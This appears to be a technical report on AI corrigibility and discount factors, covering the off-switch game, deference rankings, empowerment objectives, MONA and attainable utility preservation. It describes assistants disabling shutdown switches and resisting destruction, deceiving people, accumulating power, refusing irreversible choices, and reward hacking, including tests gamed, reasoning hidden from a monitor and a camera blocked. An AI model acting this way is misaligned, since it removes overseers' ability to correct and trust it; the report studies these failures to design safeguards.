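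In the off-switch game, the assistant's only source of information is the principal's decision, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is an important limitation. They write that an assistant with other sources may have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources and then decide whether to act. This plan is more attractive to a patient assistant, because the time spent learning is short compared with the future in which it can use what it has learned.

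The objection is weaker under some conditions:

- **The principal never stops a right goal.** With e = 0, deferring is better at every γ, although its value is still limited to 5. A small error rate is enough to bring the problem back. At e = 0.001, the sign changes at about γ = 0.9998, an effective horizon of roughly 5,500 steps.
- **Stops are reversible.** If the principal would notice a mistaken stop and restart the assistant by step 60, both sides of the comparison last 50 steps. Deferring is then better by 0.19 at γ = 0.9 and by 1.96 at γ = 0.99.
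- **The goal keeps changing.** An assistant can't finish learning preferences that it will soon have to learn again. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a repeated game in which the reward in each round depends on the person's private state in that round. In such a setting, a correction may tell the assistant something new however long it has worked for the principal.

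Deference can also fail without any learning, if the assistant's model is wrong from the start. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example with a sign error. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person and a safe one is worth 1, where θ is either 0 or 1 with equal probability. There is a 10 per cent chance that the designers have mistakenly programmed the assistant to value the risky action at 2 + 52θ. That is more than 1 for both values of θ, so nothing the person says about θ can change the assistant's choice, and it ignores an instruction to shut down. The probability that the assistant is faulty and θ = 1 is 5 per cent, and in that case the person loses 50. This reduces the expected value of the game by 2.5, which is more than the 2 the person could gain at most.

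Carey then tries several repairs. If the machine has no choice but to obey a shutdown command, the person can achieve an expected value of 0.9. But if there is a route on which the button doesn't work, the faulty version takes it. A large reward for shutting down makes even the correct version shut down, so it achieves nothing. If the reward equals what the machine would have earned by continuing, the machine bypasses the button when doing so brings a slight benefit and leaves it alone when doing so brings a slight disadvantage.

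Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same problems and that "problematic discount rates" can cause related ones, but does not work out an example. The calculation above provides one, since the assistant defers when γ = 0.98 and takes control when γ = 0.99. A designer who meant to give it an effective horizon of 50 steps but gave it 100 would therefore have handed it control by mistake. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should not depend on the rest of the system being free of errors. He recommends a small module that developers can verify separately and that the machine has no incentive to remove.

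### Ranking deference above the task

A designer could instead reward deference directly, so that it doesn't depend on what the assistant expects to learn. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes an objective that rewards the assistant for five things, in decreasing order of weight: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The task reward is capped in size at B, and the weights are far enough apart that no gain from the task can outweigh the loss from a breach of deference in the same round.

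In a single round, Nayebi proves that the best policy is always to propose an action and wait. This no longer depends on how sure the assistant is of its goal (p) or how often the principal makes mistakes (e). Garber and colleagues (2025) found that, in the off-switch game, giving the principal more information can weaken an assistant's incentive to wait, because the decision to wait itself conveys information. This doesn't happen under Nayebi's ranking, where the incentive is the same whatever each side knows.

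The drawback is that the assistant defers even when it knows better. In the single-review calculation with p = 0.98 and γ = 0.99, it would give up the 2.62 that taking control was worth. The principal also has to answer a request for approval of every action, and the protection is only as good as those answers. Nayebi proves that a corrigible assistant can still be harmful. In his example, the proposed action is worth −2 and shutdown is worth −1, but the principal approves everything.

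Nayebi then extends the game to T rounds with a discount factor γ, which makes the proof harder when the assistant is patient (γ close to 1). He replaces one unauthorised action with a request for approval and checks that the assistant gains overall. The assistant gains at least a certain margin in that round, but the change might make every later round worse. It could lose up to 2Mγ/(1−γ) over those later rounds, where M is the most it can earn in a round. At γ = 0.99, that is 198M.

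A heavier weight on deference raises the margin, but it also raises M and therefore the possible loss. Nayebi finds that the margin grows faster than the possible loss only if γ is below 0.5, and that the part of the objective concerning irreversible effects needs a γ below 1/3 at best. He considers these conditions separately, but M includes all the weights. No choice of weights meets all the conditions at once unless γ is below 1/11, or about 0.09 (own calculation), which means the assistant gives little weight to anything past the next step.

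At higher discount factors, Nayebi recommends capping the size of rewards (clipping) to limit the possible loss from later rounds. At γ = 0.99, the cap on later rewards would have to be less than M/99 (own calculation). Applying the same cap to the current round would also shrink the margin, so the designer would have to treat later rounds differently from the current one.

The condition on γ reflects a real incentive. Deference outranks everything else within a round, but a patient assistant will breach it once to secure many later rounds of good behaviour. Suppose the earlier assistant, which earns 1 per step and faces a 5 per cent risk of shutdown, now earns that reward for waiting for approval (own illustration). If it disables the switch without permission, it earns −1 instead of 1 in that round and pays a further penalty of 1, a total loss of 3. At γ = 0.5, that is more than it would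 give up to remove the risk, so it leaves the switch alone. At γ = 0.99, the loss is far less than it would give up, so it disables the switch to keep collecting its reward for waiting for approval.

Nayebi also allows for errors in what the assistant has learned and in how well it plans. If there are no errors and the margins are large enough, the assistant never breaks the rules. Otherwise, his upper bound on the probability of a breach is proportional to the sum of 1/γ^t over all rounds. Over ten rounds, this sum is about 10 at γ = 0.99, 17 at γ = 0.9, and 540 billion at γ = 0.05, which is low enough to do without clipping (own calculation). An assistant that gives almost no weight to the tenth round can behave badly in it and still count as a nearly optimal planner. A very low discount factor therefore makes the ranking easy to enforce in the current round, but the guarantee for later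 rounds becomes meaningless unless there are almost no errors.

The proof that the principal benefits overall is also weaker over several rounds. It is informative only if the assistant's expected task reward is at least B in every safe round. B is also the maximum, so the assistant would need a perfect score every time, and even then the formula allows no error (own deduction). This is because the proof allows for immediate shutdown being worth as much as B per round. If shutdown were worth 0, the same argument would give a useful guarantee for any assistant that does some good when it behaves safely.

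Nayebi proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent, such as one that an attacker has modified, will ever break these rules. Checking a fixed number of steps is feasible but can't rule out a later breach. For example, an assistant that deferred until it learned its goal at step 60 and then took control would pass a 50-step test.

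## An assistant whose objective is its principal's power

The assistants in the previous section deferred because they were unsure what the principal wanted. A designer can instead leave the principal's goals out of the objective and reward the assistant for how much the principal is able to do. This objective involves two discount rates, which affect the principal's control in different ways. One is used to measure the principal's power, and the other sets how much weight the assistant gives to that power at later dates.

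### Empowerment and its look-ahead

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of influence over later states. It is the channel capacity between a sequence of T actions and the state that follows, which is the most information, in bits, that the choice of actions could carry about the outcome. If the effects of actions are deterministic, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the person could reach. Someone who could be in any of eight places after T steps has 3 bits of empowerment, and someone who will end up in the same place whatever they do has none.

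Suppose a person is four steps from a locked door (own illustration). With a horizon of T = 3, unlocking the door adds nothing to the person's empowerment, because they couldn't get through it in time. An assistant that maximises the person's empowerment at T = 3 therefore has no reason to fetch the key, even though unlocking the door may add a great deal at T = 10.

A discounted look-ahead has no such cut-off. Heitzig and Potham describe the measure used by Vivek Myers and colleagues in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) as a discounted version of channel capacity. Under discounting, a door four steps away matters at both γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, while a door fifty steps away matters a lot at 0.99 but hardly at all at 0.9.

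In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained assistants on a reward with two parts, one for general requirements such as avoiding collisions and the other equal to the person's empowerment multiplied by a coefficient. The assistant maximises the discounted sum of this reward, so the design contains both kinds of patience. T determines which states count towards the person's empowerment, and γ determines how much weight the assistant gives to that empowerment at later times.

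In Du and colleagues' first test, heavy blocks trap a simulated person on a grid. The assistant can move the blocks but doesn't know which cell the person wants to reach. They compared this assistant with others that infer the goal from the person's movements. The table gives the results of 100 trials with the person in the centre and a block on each side.

| Assistant | Person reaches the goal | Average steps when successful |
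|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers the goal from all cells | 50% | 2.27 |
| Raises empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

The inferring assistants failed when they put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside it and gave no further clues. The empowering assistant avoided this mistake, but the person took nearly twice as long to reach the goal as with the best inferring assistant.

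The second test used Lunar Lander, a video game in which players fire thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Twenty people played 50 rounds with an ordinary software copilot and 50 with an empowering one, neither of which could see the flags. Exact empowerment takes too long to compute during play, so Du and colleagues replaced it with the variance of the craft's final position over ten random continuations. Players landed successfully in 17 per cent of rounds with the ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with the empowering one. They also reported a greater sense of control with the empowering copilot, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Their comments suggest that they gained stability but lost some control over the side thrusters.

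When the coefficient on empowerment was too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. A hovering craft can still reach many landing places, and landing removes those options, so an assistant that values only the range of possible outcomes has a reason never to land.

### When helping one person disempowers another

In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) added a bystander to the grid. The assistant serves one person, the principal, while the bystander pursues their own goal nearby. The two people do not compete, since each earns a reward for reaching a goal cell and both can stand on the same cell at once. As in Harris and Suo's maze, the people learned their behaviour beside an assistant that moved at random, and did not change it afterwards. Yang and colleagues then trained the assistant to raise the principal's empowerment or one of three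 related measures.

The assistant had four versions. One can push and pull adjacent boxes, one can only push them, one has no body and can move any box, and one can also freeze the bystander for four steps. In each version's example grid, the assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment, whichever of the four measures was used. In the push-and-pull grid, the assistant pushed a box into a hallway and left it there, shutting the bystander in. It could have helped the principal just as much by stepping aside. The assistant that could freeze the bystander did so more and more as training went on, although its objective did not include the bystander.

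Yang and colleagues then moved the goals around to make 110 layouts of the push-and-pull grid. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, so the result did not depend on the two people wanting the same thing. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway itself, so the assistant could not push the box there. The grids were hand-designed to include a bottleneck, and Yang and colleagues note that disempowerment does not occur in every spatial arrangement, so this rate is weak evidence of how common the problem would be elsewhere.

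An assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment did much less harm. Compared with a random assistant, it raised the bystander's empowerment in about half of the 106 layouts and left it about the same in the rest. However, the principal's reward fell significantly.

Du and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both choose the look-ahead T in advance and report results for only one value, so neither study shows what happens when it changes. A longer horizon could make things better or worse for the bystander. The assistant might find that a distant obstacle makes no lasting difference to the principal, or it might find more hallways within range that are worth blocking.

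### Counting the goals a person can attain

Heitzig and Potham object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals, and that it assumes people make no mistakes. They build their own measure from the goals a person might have. A goal is a set of states of the world, such as all those in which the person owns a house. The assistant considers a wide range of possible goals, without trying to find out which one the person has, and uses a model of how the person would act if they had each one.

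The person's capability to attain a goal g from state s is

C(s) = 1 if s is already in g, and otherwise C(s) = γ_h × the average of C over the possible next states.

If s is a final state outside g, C is 0. Capability is therefore the probability of attaining the goal, discounted by γ_h for every step of delay. Heitzig and Potham justify the discount on the ground that goals can become irrelevant over time. The person's power, in bits, is

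I(s) = log₂ of the sum of C(s)^ζ over all possible goals.

The exponent ζ must be greater than 1, which gives more weight to goals the person can attain reliably. The suggested value is 2. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, each with two further possible outcomes, has four goals with a capability of 1/2 each. The squares add up to 1, so this person has 0 bits of power, even though more outcomes are possible.

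The factor γ_h determines whether a distant opportunity counts as power. Suppose a principal can either keep their savings and be able to attain any one of four goals at the next step, or spend the money on a qualification and be able to attain any one of sixteen goals ten steps from now (own illustration, with ζ = 2).

| γ_h | Power with savings | Power with qualification |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.70 bits | 0.96 bits |
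| 0.99 | 1.97 bits | 3.71 bits |

By this measure, the qualification reduces the principal's power at γ_h = 0.9 and nearly doubles it at γ_h = 0.99. The effect changes from a reduction to an increase at about γ_h = 0.926. An assistant that maximises the principal's current power would therefore advise against the course at 0.9 and recommend it at 0.99, even if its own discount rate stayed the same.

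If each extra option makes the person more likely to choose wrongly, their power eventually falls as the number of options grows. In a simple model of human error, Heitzig and Potham find that the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person picks the option that serves their goal. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19 (own calculation).

### Adding up over people and dates

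Heitzig and Potham's objective has no single principal. It covers everyone the assistant affects, and combines their power as

P(s) = −log₂ of the sum over people of 2^(−ξI).

In the formula above, each person adds a penalty that grows as their power shrinks. With ξ = 1, the penalty is 1/8 for someone with 3 bits and 1/2 for someone with 1 bit. Suppose a principal and a bystander have 3 bits each, and the assistant could transfer 2 bits from the bystander to the principal (own illustration). An assistant that maximised the sum of their bits, as in Yang and colleagues' joint objective, would be indifferent to the transfer, because the total stays at 6. An assistant that maximised P would have a reason not to make it, because P would fall from 2 bits to 0.9.

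This protection is deliberately strong. At ξ = 1, if two people have 1 bit each, no gain to one could make up for the assistant taking the other's last bit. A principal might reasonably complain that such an assistant isn't really theirs. Heitzig and Potham also consider using the measure as a constraint, so that the assistant pursues its current principal's goals as long as aggregate human power does not decline in the long run.

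The assistant uses the second discount factor, γ_r, to add up power over time. Each step has a penalty of 2^(−ηP), and the assistant weights the penalty t steps away by γ_r^t. Long-term power is minus the logarithm of the total. Another parameter, ρ, controls aversion to uncertainty, and setting it to 1 makes the total inside the logarithm an ordinary expected discounted sum.

Suppose an assistant with a single principal can give them either 3 bits of power for twenty steps and then 1 bit for ever, or 2 bits throughout (own illustration, with ξ, η and ρ all set to 1). At γ_r = 0.9 it chooses the temporary gain, and at 0.99 it keeps the principal's power steady. It switches at about 0.947, whereas an assistant that added up discounted bits would switch at 0.966. The penalty formula therefore makes the assistant protect the principal's later options at a somewhat lower γ_r, because it gives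 more weight to a period of low power than to an equally long period of high power.

In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham tested an earlier version of the objective on a small grid, where a locked door separates a person from part of the map. In all five training runs, the assistant learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move aside so the person could pass, without knowing where the person wanted to go. Both γ_h and γ_r were 0.99 in every run, so the experiment gives no evidence about the effect of either. It also included only one person and gave the assistant no way to gain at that person's expense. The 2026 paper is purely theoretical and leaves scalable methods and empirical validation to a companion paper.

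### What happens to distant goals

Several of Heitzig and Potham's axioms require delay invariance, meaning that the ranking of situations must stay the same if every person's capability to attain every goal shrinks by the same factor, as it would if everything took longer. Together with their other axioms, this requirement leads to the exponent ζ in the measure of individual power and to the exponential penalties in the later steps.

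Suppose all of a person's goals are d steps away, and one action would leave eight of them attainable while another would leave two (own illustration, with ζ = 2). The person's power is 3 + 2d log₂γ_h bits after the first action and 1 + 2d log₂γ_h bits after the second. The difference is 2 bits for any d.

The size of the difference matters because the assistant chooses actions randomly, each with a probability proportional to 2 to the power β_rQ, where Q is the long-term human power it expects after the action. Heitzig and Potham keep β_r finite so that the assistant does not pursue an imperfect measure to extremes. If β_r and the other parameters are all 1, the assistant is four times as likely to choose the first action as the second at any distance. With an ordinary reward of 8 or 2 discounted at 0.9, the same rule would make it only 1.02 times as likely to choose the better action at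 a distance of fifty steps. The assistant's preference does not weaken with distance, which is why Heitzig and Potham say their policy discourages disempowerment in the far future too.

The invariance is exact only when the delay affects every goal equally, and most people have some goals close at hand. Suppose the person can also attain any of four other goals at the next step, whatever the assistant does, and the eight goals at stake are fifty steps away. Losing six of those eight then reduces the person's measured power by 0.56 bits at γ_h = 0.99, but by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit at γ_h = 0.9, because the nearby goals account for almost all of the measure at the lower value (own calculation).

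A high γ_r can make up for a low γ_h here. Once the eight goals are one step away, having lost six of them reduces the person's power by one bit at either setting of γ_h, provided the four other goals are still available. An assistant with γ_r near 1 gives that later loss nearly full weight today, so the far future is least protected when both discount factors are low.

### How often to ask for confirmation

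The difference between the two factors is clearest in an example about confirming orders. A principal wants the assistant to do either A or B, but sometimes gives the wrong order. Before hearing any order, the assistant commits to a number k. It acts once it has received k matching orders in a row, counting the first. If an order doesn't match, the process starts again. Each order takes one step.

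Asking more often reduces mistakes but takes longer. With a 10 per cent error rate, the assistant does the wrong thing 10 per cent of the time if it acts on the first order, 1.2 per cent of the time if it requires two and 0.14 per cent if it requires three. The average wait rises from one step to 2.4 steps with two orders and 4.1 with three (own calculation).

To find the best k, let e be the error rate. The chance that all k orders are right is (1−e)^k, and the chance that they are all wrong is e^k. Let q be the chance that they differ, which is 1 − (1−e)^k − e^k. The principal's capability to get what they want is then

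C = γ_h^k (1−e)^k / (1 − γ_h^k q).

The numerator is the discounted chance of success in the first round, and the denominator accounts for possible restarts. The assistant's best choice is the k that maximizes C. The table gives C for e = 10 per cent.

| γ_h | 1 order | 2 orders | 3 orders | 4 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | **0.810** | 0.768 | 0.662 | 0.556 |
| 0.99 | 0.891 | **0.964** | 0.958 | 0.941 |
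| 0.999 | 0.899 | 0.985 | **0.995** | 0.994 |

The best number of orders is 1 at γ_h = 0.9, 2 at 0.99 and 3 at 0.999. Heitzig and Potham give the result for 0.99, and the other two are calculated from their formula. A principal who discounts steeply loses more from the delay of a second order than they gain from fewer mistakes.

The proposition sets γ_r to 0, so the assistant considers only how much power the principal has in the very next state. It still asks a far-sighted principal for confirmation, because the measure of the principal's present power already includes their future. An assistant can therefore treat a person's long-term options carefully without giving any weight to later dates itself. Heitzig and Potham (2025) add that the assistant asks for even more confirmations if γ_r is above 0, since every delay lets the principal keep the decision for longer.

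γ_h alone is unlikely to make the assistant ask for ever. When γ_h is close to 1, the best k is roughly ln(1−γ_h)/ln e, where e is the error rate. At a 10 per cent error rate, this means one more order for each tenfold increase in the effective horizon, or only six orders at a horizon of a million steps (own calculation). The assistant always obeys in the end, because if it never carried out its principal's orders, the principal would be unable to attain either goal.

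The error rate has a less regular effect. At γ_h = 0.99, the best number of orders is 1 if the principal errs 1 per cent of the time, 2 at 10 per cent and 3 at 30 per cent, but it falls back to 2 at 48 per cent (own calculation). At that rate orders are little better than guesses, so requiring a long run of matching orders mostly produces restarts.

This behaviour comes close to deference. The assistant follows instructions and guards against slips, even though it is certain of its own objective. Heitzig and Potham also show that it would commit in advance to responding to orders predictably, because people can plan better when they know what the assistant will do. They argue that an assistant that maximised channel capacity would have no reason to do either, because channel capacity doesn't account for human mistakes or beliefs.

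### Pausing and destruction

The same objective gives the assistant a reason to resist being destroyed. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the assistant can enable or disable its own pause and destroy buttons. Enabling a button gives the person more power, because it lets them attain one more kind of outcome. But the person can do less while the assistant is paused, and loses its help permanently if they destroy it. For most settings, the assistant enables the pause button and disables the destroy button.

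In the paper's numerical example, the person can attain the equivalent of 100 goals with the assistant's help and 90 without it. The assistant expects the person to pause it with probability p at each step and destroy it with probability q. The table shows the largest probabilities at which the assistant would still enable each button, calculated for this report from the paper's equations with ξ and η set to 1. The last column assumes p is 5 per cent.

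| γ_r | Chance of a pause it will accept | Chance of destruction it will accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.1% | 0.94% |
| 0.99 | 9.2% | 0.086% |
| 0.999 | 9.1% | 0.0085% |

Patience makes almost no difference to how the assistant values the pause button. The person loses some help during a pause but gets it back when they lift it, so the disadvantages of a pause grow with γ_r at nearly the same rate as the advantage of having the button. If the assistant is destroyed, the person loses that help at every later step, so the total loss grows with the effective horizon. If the horizon becomes ten times as long, the assistant accepts only about a tenth of the previous risk of destruction.

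This resembles the shutdown results, in which a patient agent gives up more to stay in operation, but here the motive is the assistant's usefulness to people. Its behaviour therefore depends heavily on its estimate of that usefulness. At γ_r = 0.99, if it believed that the person could attain only 50 goals without it instead of 90, it would disable even the pause button once it expected a pause more than about 1 per cent of the time (own calculation). The more people depended on an assistant, or the more it overestimated its usefulness, the less control they would have over it.

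Heitzig and Potham suggest reducing such dependence by making the assistant plan as if, at each step, its chance of breaking down were greater than 1 − γ_r. At γ_r = 0.99, that is more than 1 per cent, so the assistant would expect to fail within its effective horizon. It would then have a reason to leave people able to manage without it. Heitzig and Potham also propose having it assume a small chance that it will become corrupted and start to minimise human power.

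A patient assistant may withhold some options from people for the same reason that it protects itself. The 2025 paper considers an option that adds slightly to a person's power but would leave them permanently unable to do almost anything if they used it. For a person with the equivalent of 100 goals, an assistant with γ_r = 0.9 provides the option only if the chance of their using it is below about 1 in 90,000 per step. At γ_r = 0.99, that chance must be below about 1 in a million.

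The calculation does not depend on whether the person has good reasons for their choice. Few people would object to caution in such an extreme case, but an assistant that applied the same calculation to smaller irreversible decisions, such as an order to spend all of the person's savings on a non-refundable purchase, would have more reason to refuse as γ_r rose.

### Power the assistant gains along the way

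The objective does not limit the assistant's own power, and Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the assistant may gain more power than the people it serves. In their example, the assistant opens a series of boxes containing switches that each control one aspect of the world. Fewer than half the switches in each box have labels a person can read. The assistant hands those over and keeps the rest, because passing on switches the person couldn't use would delay opening the next box. If every box holds ten switches and three are readable, the person controls 60 switches after twenty boxes and the assistant controls 140 (own illustration).

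In this version, the assistant does not flip its switches, because it gains nothing by doing so. But if the next box opens only after someone has flipped all the leftover switches, the assistant flips them. Its power then grows, and it uses that power only to give the person more. Research could follow the same pattern if an assistant shares all its findings but only it can understand many of them.

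Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem, as long as the person's power is growing too. Their own safeguards suggest one reason to worry, which is that the assistant might hold many switches if it later becomes corrupted. The assistant also sometimes takes a bad action by mistake, because its choice rule uses a finite β_r. Heitzig and Potham note that if some switches could destroy the world and later boxes held more of these switches, the assistant would eventually do better to stop opening boxes. They do not work out how γ_h or γ_r would change how much power it had accumulated by then.

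The assistant may also have a reason to mislead people about one another. In one example, two people each choose whether to cooperate. If both correctly predict each other's choice, one is certain to attain their goal and the other has a 1 in 3 chance. If each wrongly believes that the other will refuse to cooperate, both cooperate, and each has a 3 in 4 chance. The objective ranks the more equal outcome higher, so the assistant prefers to leave them deceived. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising any gap between people's beliefs about each other and the assistant's predictions, which would give it a reason to share what it knows.

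## Two designs that limit the agent's own long-run control

An assistant with a discount factor near 0 would give up almost nothing to control a shutdown button, but it would also turn down most investments. Two designs are meant to preserve foresight while limiting what the agent gains for itself. Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA) trains a short-sighted agent and relies on an overseer for foresight. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), an older design, keeps the agent far-sighted but penalises actions that change how much the agent could achieve.

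### A short-sighted agent and a far-sighted overseer

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want. At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, set out to prevent the kind that takes several steps, such as disabling a sensor now in order to cheat later. Their training signal works as follows:

1. The agent takes an action and receives any immediate reward for it, rᴵ.
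2. An overseer judges how much the action helps the rest of the task, without seeing what actually happens next, and gives an approval reward, rᴬ.
3. Training makes the agent more likely to choose actions with a high rᴵ + rᴬ. Rewards from later steps have no effect on how it learns to act at this one.

This amounts to setting γ to 0 and adding approval. The agent can still make long plans, but only by following the overseer's judgement of each step. Heitzig and Potham's impatient robot, which still asks for confirmation, works similarly because its immediate reward already accounts for the principal's future.

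Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its present state, reward and approval, but not any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. A savings assistant trained with MONA would gain nothing in training from changing the account password now in order to use the money next year (own illustration). It would still gain from persuading the overseer that the change was a good idea.

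### What the experiments found

In the first of three experiments, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, writes ten test cases for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. It earns a reward for tests that are valid and correct, even if they are too easy. Asked to write a function that sorts a list, a model that had gone through about 500 steps of ordinary training wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA model's code sorted the list. MONA scored lower on the training reward but higher on separate, high-quality tests.

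In the second test, which is about hidden reasoning, the model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, the correct answer always matches nationality but matches the applicant's cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.4. The ordinary model exceeded this by describing the same finances more negatively for applicants it should reject, which a monitor looking for mentions of nationality missed. MONA scored close to 0.4, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

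The third test, Camera Dropbox, is a 4×4 grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push in both boxes for twice the reward. Ordinary training led neural-network agents to this trick 91.5 per cent of the time and to the intended behaviour 7.7 per cent of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 per cent. When Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from an agent that always cheated, it unlearned the trick, so MONA changed the agent's incentives as well as which strategies it happened to discover.

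These tests compare MONA with full-length training, but designers can also give the agent an intermediate, fixed horizon of several steps. In Camera Dropbox, longer horizons generally improved performance but made cheating more common. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent began to cheat only at longer horizons. Designers of real systems won't usually know how many steps a harmful plan needs.

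A shorter horizon does not always make an agent safer or less capable. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small problem in which an agent looking one step ahead gets a total reward of 91 and one looking two steps ahead gets −91. A short-sighted agent can also happen to take the first step of a harmful plan because that step is rewarded immediately. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training an agent to search for such plans.

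### Who keeps the principal's options open?

A short-horizon agent has no reason of its own to leave its principal with choices. In the earlier savings example, a non-refundable purchase is worth 20 now, and the same money could buy something worth 30 in ten steps (own illustration). Without approval, a MONA assistant compares 20 for buying with 0 for saving, and buys. It saves the money only if the overseer's approval for saving is worth more than 20.

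The assistant therefore saves if the overseer discounts the later benefit at γ = 0.99 and buys if the overseer uses γ = 0.9. Protecting the principal's options now depends on the overseer's discount factor. Even a patient overseer may not foresee the need. If the overseer uses γ = 0.99 but thinks the later opportunity is only 60 per cent likely, approval for saving falls from 27.1 to 16.3 and the assistant spends the money. The overseer must also renew the approval at every step until the money is needed.

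In the Camera Dropbox environment, the agent depended on the overseer's judgement. Without approval, it needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all. With noisy approval, it could still do well at some horizons, so the overseer's foresight need not be perfect. However, the approval came from a policy that already solved the task in the intended way, and a real overseer would have to supply that knowledge.

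One apparent solution, letting the overseer see what happens after each action, can bring back reward hacking. This happened in the loan test when Farquhar and colleagues gave the rewritten application to a fixed copy of the model and based approval on the copy's decision. The agent learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summary. A prediction market could fail in a similar way, because traders might notice the hidden information, correctly predict a high reward and bid up the approval without telling anyone why.

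The safest and most restrictive form of approval is based on whether the overseer could complete the task after the agent's action. A less restrictive form is based on the overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be if the agent continues. If the overseer instead waits for the final result and uses it to reward earlier actions, MONA becomes ordinary training.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the ideal approval with simple classifiers trained to recognise intended behaviour and cheating. In his best run, the agent never cheated, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. These pilots used 768 to 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and he ran most configurations only once. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat, so the result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.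 It does suggest that building a useful overseer may be harder than making the agent short-sighted.

### The case for and against a short horizon

The main argument for a short horizon is that it prevents training from rewarding a harmful long-term plan even if people don't recognise the plan. An ordinary agent penalised by a monitor may learn to hide its actions, but a MONA agent gains nothing from hiding the first half of a plan unless hiding it earns immediate reward or approval.

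MONA does not remove the incentive for harmful actions that are rewarded immediately. In the programming test, for example, a model would still have an incentive to write code that lists the expected answers. Designers therefore have to keep steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate. A one-step horizon does not protect a savings account if the assistant managing it can empty it in one step (own illustration).

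Short-sighted training also does not guarantee a short-sighted agent. A model trained to predict one word at a time can write coherent paragraphs, and a MONA agent might pursue long-term goals it acquired some other way. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and cite Richard Ngo's argument that a model may learn to optimise on its own. Their theorem covers only the incentives that training creates, so the earlier results about patient agents could still apply to an agent with goals from another source.

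### Penalising changes in what the agent can do

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced AUP for designers who expect to correct an agent's reward function after seeing its mistakes. A correction is of little use if a factory robot has already broken the equipment it needs. The designers don't know what the correct reward will be, so they choose a set of auxiliary goals and penalise the agent for changing its ability to pursue them:

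Penalty(s, a) = the sum, over auxiliary goals i, of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|.

Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest expected discounted reward the agent could get for goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal. The agent receives its ordinary reward minus λ × Penalty/Scale, where λ sets how cautious the agent is and Scale is the total value of the auxiliary goals if the agent does nothing. POWER also uses optimal values for many goals, but it averages them, so gains on some goals can cancel out losses on others, whereas AUP prevents this by adding up the absolute changes.

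The agent never has to pursue these goals, which can be random. In one test, five random goals were enough to stop it from pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner. A low discount factor γ makes each goal's value depend heavily on the agent's immediate surroundings, so even ordinary movement brings a large penalty. The best γ in the crate test was about 0.996, an effective horizon of 250 steps. Performance fell as γ got closer to 1 because the auxiliary values became harder to learn.

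### The off-switch example

AUP can discourage an agent from resisting shutdown because it penalises gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to pursue goals. An agent that avoids shutdown is better able to pursue almost any goal than if it had let people turn it off, and a penalty for losses alone would not apply to that gain.

The comparison with doing nothing has to look far enough ahead. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the agent will shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. The only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent is running. They value disabling the switch immediately at 1/(1−γ). They value waiting one step at γ/(1−γ), because an agent pursuing that goal could still disable the switch at the second step. The two values differ by 1, however patient the agent is.

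If the agent compares full rollouts, in which it does nothing for both steps, the alternative is shutdown, which has a value of 0, so the penalty is 1/(1−γ). The table also shows how small the one-step penalty is relative to Scale (own calculation from their formulas).

| γ | Penalty, one step of inaction | Penalty, full rollouts | One-step penalty divided by Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 10 | 11% |
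| 0.99 | 1 | 100 | 1.0% |
| 0.999 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

After scaling, the one-step version protects less as γ rises. Strictly, its penalty should be 0, because the agent is still running during the step when it waits (own calculation).

The experiments matched this analysis. AUP with rollouts passed all five of the paper's grid tests, including one that required leaving an off switch alone. The one-step version failed the off-switch test, as did a version that penalised only losses. Relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises making states harder to reach, failed the off-switch test and another in which the agent had to rescue a vase without putting it back in danger.

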